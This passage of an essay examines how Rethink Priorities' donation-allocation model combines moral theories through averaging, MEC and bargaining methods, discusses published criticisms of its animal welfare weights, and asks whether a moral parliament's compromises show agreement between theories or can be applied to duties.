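At launch, the model combined 14 worldviews using up to nine methods. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it now uses six, including MEC and Nash bargaining. Each method divides the whole budget, and the final allocation is an average weighted by Rethink Priorities' credence in each method. On launch day, commenter Chris Leong put the share for animal welfare at 46%. The split changes as Rethink Priorities revises the model.

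Averaging across methods limits how much any one method can affect the allocation. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which a donor has $10 million and 20% credence in a worldview that values the far future. That worldview's top project, which reduces the risk of pandemics, gets a score of about 10³¹, while the other worldview's top project gets about 20,000. Under MEC, the pandemic project gets all $10 million. If the donor instead splits the money between the worldviews in proportion to credence, it gets $2 million. A donor equally confident in these two methods would average the two amounts and give it $6 million.

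But averaging does not remove MEC's sudden jumps. Suppose the hen donor gives equal credence to the three methods in the earlier table. With 9% credence in the inclusive theory, the hens get (0 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3 = 3% of the money. At 11%, they get (100 + 0 + 11) ÷ 3 = 37%. Rethink Priorities reduces this problem by recommending that donors give no method more than half of their credence and, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, by prioritizing bargaining methods.

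According to the same page, animals get so much because there are far more of them than people, some projects help large numbers of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. But some worldviews give great weight to future people, and the model gives weight to the possibility that animals matter far less than humans. Animal charities can also absorb less money than global health charities, so each extra dollar soon does less good.

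The fund's allocation shows little about what many ethical theories imply. The model leaves out virtue ethics and the capabilities approach, so neither Hursthouse nor Nussbaum has a representative. It also gives every option a single number and combines effects across individuals, which suits consequentialism. Rethink Priorities describes the model's non-consequentialist worldviews as "proxies" for the recommendations that follow from those theories. A proxy for Scanlon might give the right answer about bed nets, but by adding up harms in a way he rejects.

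### Criticism of the fund's animal weights

Vasco Grilo, who also criticised the credences in Fischer's book, objects that the Donor Compass, a quiz based on the fund's model, offers donors no option between counting only humans and giving a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight. If weight were proportional to the number of neurons, a shrimp would have about a millionth of a human's weight, a thousand times less than the 0.1% option gives it. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, replied that the quiz is deliberately simple and that an advanced version accepts any weights. The advanced version solves the problem for donors who already have precise views, though these donors have the least need for a quiz.

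Grilo also argues that a campaign against cages might do more harm than good. Hens outside cages need a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. If those insects count even slightly, the effect on them could be larger than the effect on the hens, and nobody knows whether it is good or bad. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities replied that the model leaves out such side effects for now because they are too uncertain. That is reasonable for a first version, but it means the model gives moral weight only to the animals a project sets out to help.

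Another commenter, Nick Laing, worried about bias because he thought half of the research team had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Davis answered that Laing had not identified the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health. He asked critics to point to particular inputs that were wrong. Checking inputs is the better test when there is good evidence about them. But the evidence for animal weights is so thin that several very different numbers would pass, so who chose them is still relevant.

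In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, Davis himself argues that the evidence for using any particular method is weak, and that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of ethical theory, especially for people who spread their credence over many theories. Small changes to the list of projects can also radically change such a model's results, he says. He concludes that someone properly uncertain about both theories and methods probably wouldn't strongly favour global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks over the other two.

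That conclusion supports giving animals a substantial share, but not any precise figure. Averaging several methods that disagree nearly always produces a mixed allocation, so a mixed result is not a sign that the methods, or the theories behind them, have converged.

### Does a compromise show that theories agree?

In the hen example, the human-only representative thinks the $10,000 for hens is wasted and accepts it only because another representative controls that money. The hens' 10% is therefore not robust by agreement. It is also not robust by safety, because the human-only theory gives a reason to spend the money on people.

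The shared project comes closer to agreement because both representatives prefer it to spending separately. But the human-only representative would still rather spend the whole budget on the human project, and supports the deal for the sake of people who might catch bird flu. That support depends on the rule that gave the inclusive representative a tenth of the money.

A 10% credence in a theory does not obviously entitle it to 10% of the money. When people disagree, each of them has a claim to be heard, and a compromise can be a fair way to respect those claims. A theory has no such claim, because a donor does not wrong anyone just by ignoring it. If only humans count, the $10,000 spent on hens could have protected more children from malaria, and fairness to a false theory does not make up for the harm to those children. If hens count fully, the same objection applies to the other $90,000,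 which could have helped hens that are still in cages.

Kaczmarek and colleagues can reply that the alternatives are worse. MEC requires comparing theories that may not be comparable, and it can allocate the whole budget to a theory that the donor thinks is almost certainly false. This is a good defence when the donor is undecided between theories as different as Singer's and Carruthers's, but it is less convincing for two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether hens count, because those theories share a scale.

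### Can representatives bargain over duties?

Bargaining works well for money because money can be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast this with a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes a man, George, in front of it. The bystander has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it, but the push can't be divided in proportion to those credences. Even if dangling George's legs over the track would save one stranger, it would still violate his rights.

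Harmful research raises the same problem. Suppose a researcher has 10% credence in Regan's theory and plans ten harmful experiments on animals. If the researcher cancels one to give Regan's representative a fair share, the other nine are still wrong on Regan's theory, and sparing some animals does not make up for harming others. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that deontologists may care more about whether an option is permissible than about how much value it has, and so might behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament.

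Some trades could still protect a duty. Someone with 10% credence in Regan's theory and 90% in a human-only theory might give to charity and also eat factory-farmed chicken. If their parliament settled both matters together, Regan's representative could offer to let all the donations go to people in return for a diet without chicken. Both representatives would gain. On Regan's theory, the duty not to treat animals as resources is much stricter than any duty to fund animal charities, and on the human-only theory, the extra bed nets could easily be worth more than the pleasure of eating chicken. But Regan's representative could not accept the chicken in return for larger donations to animals, because Regan's theory forbids harming some animals to benefit others.
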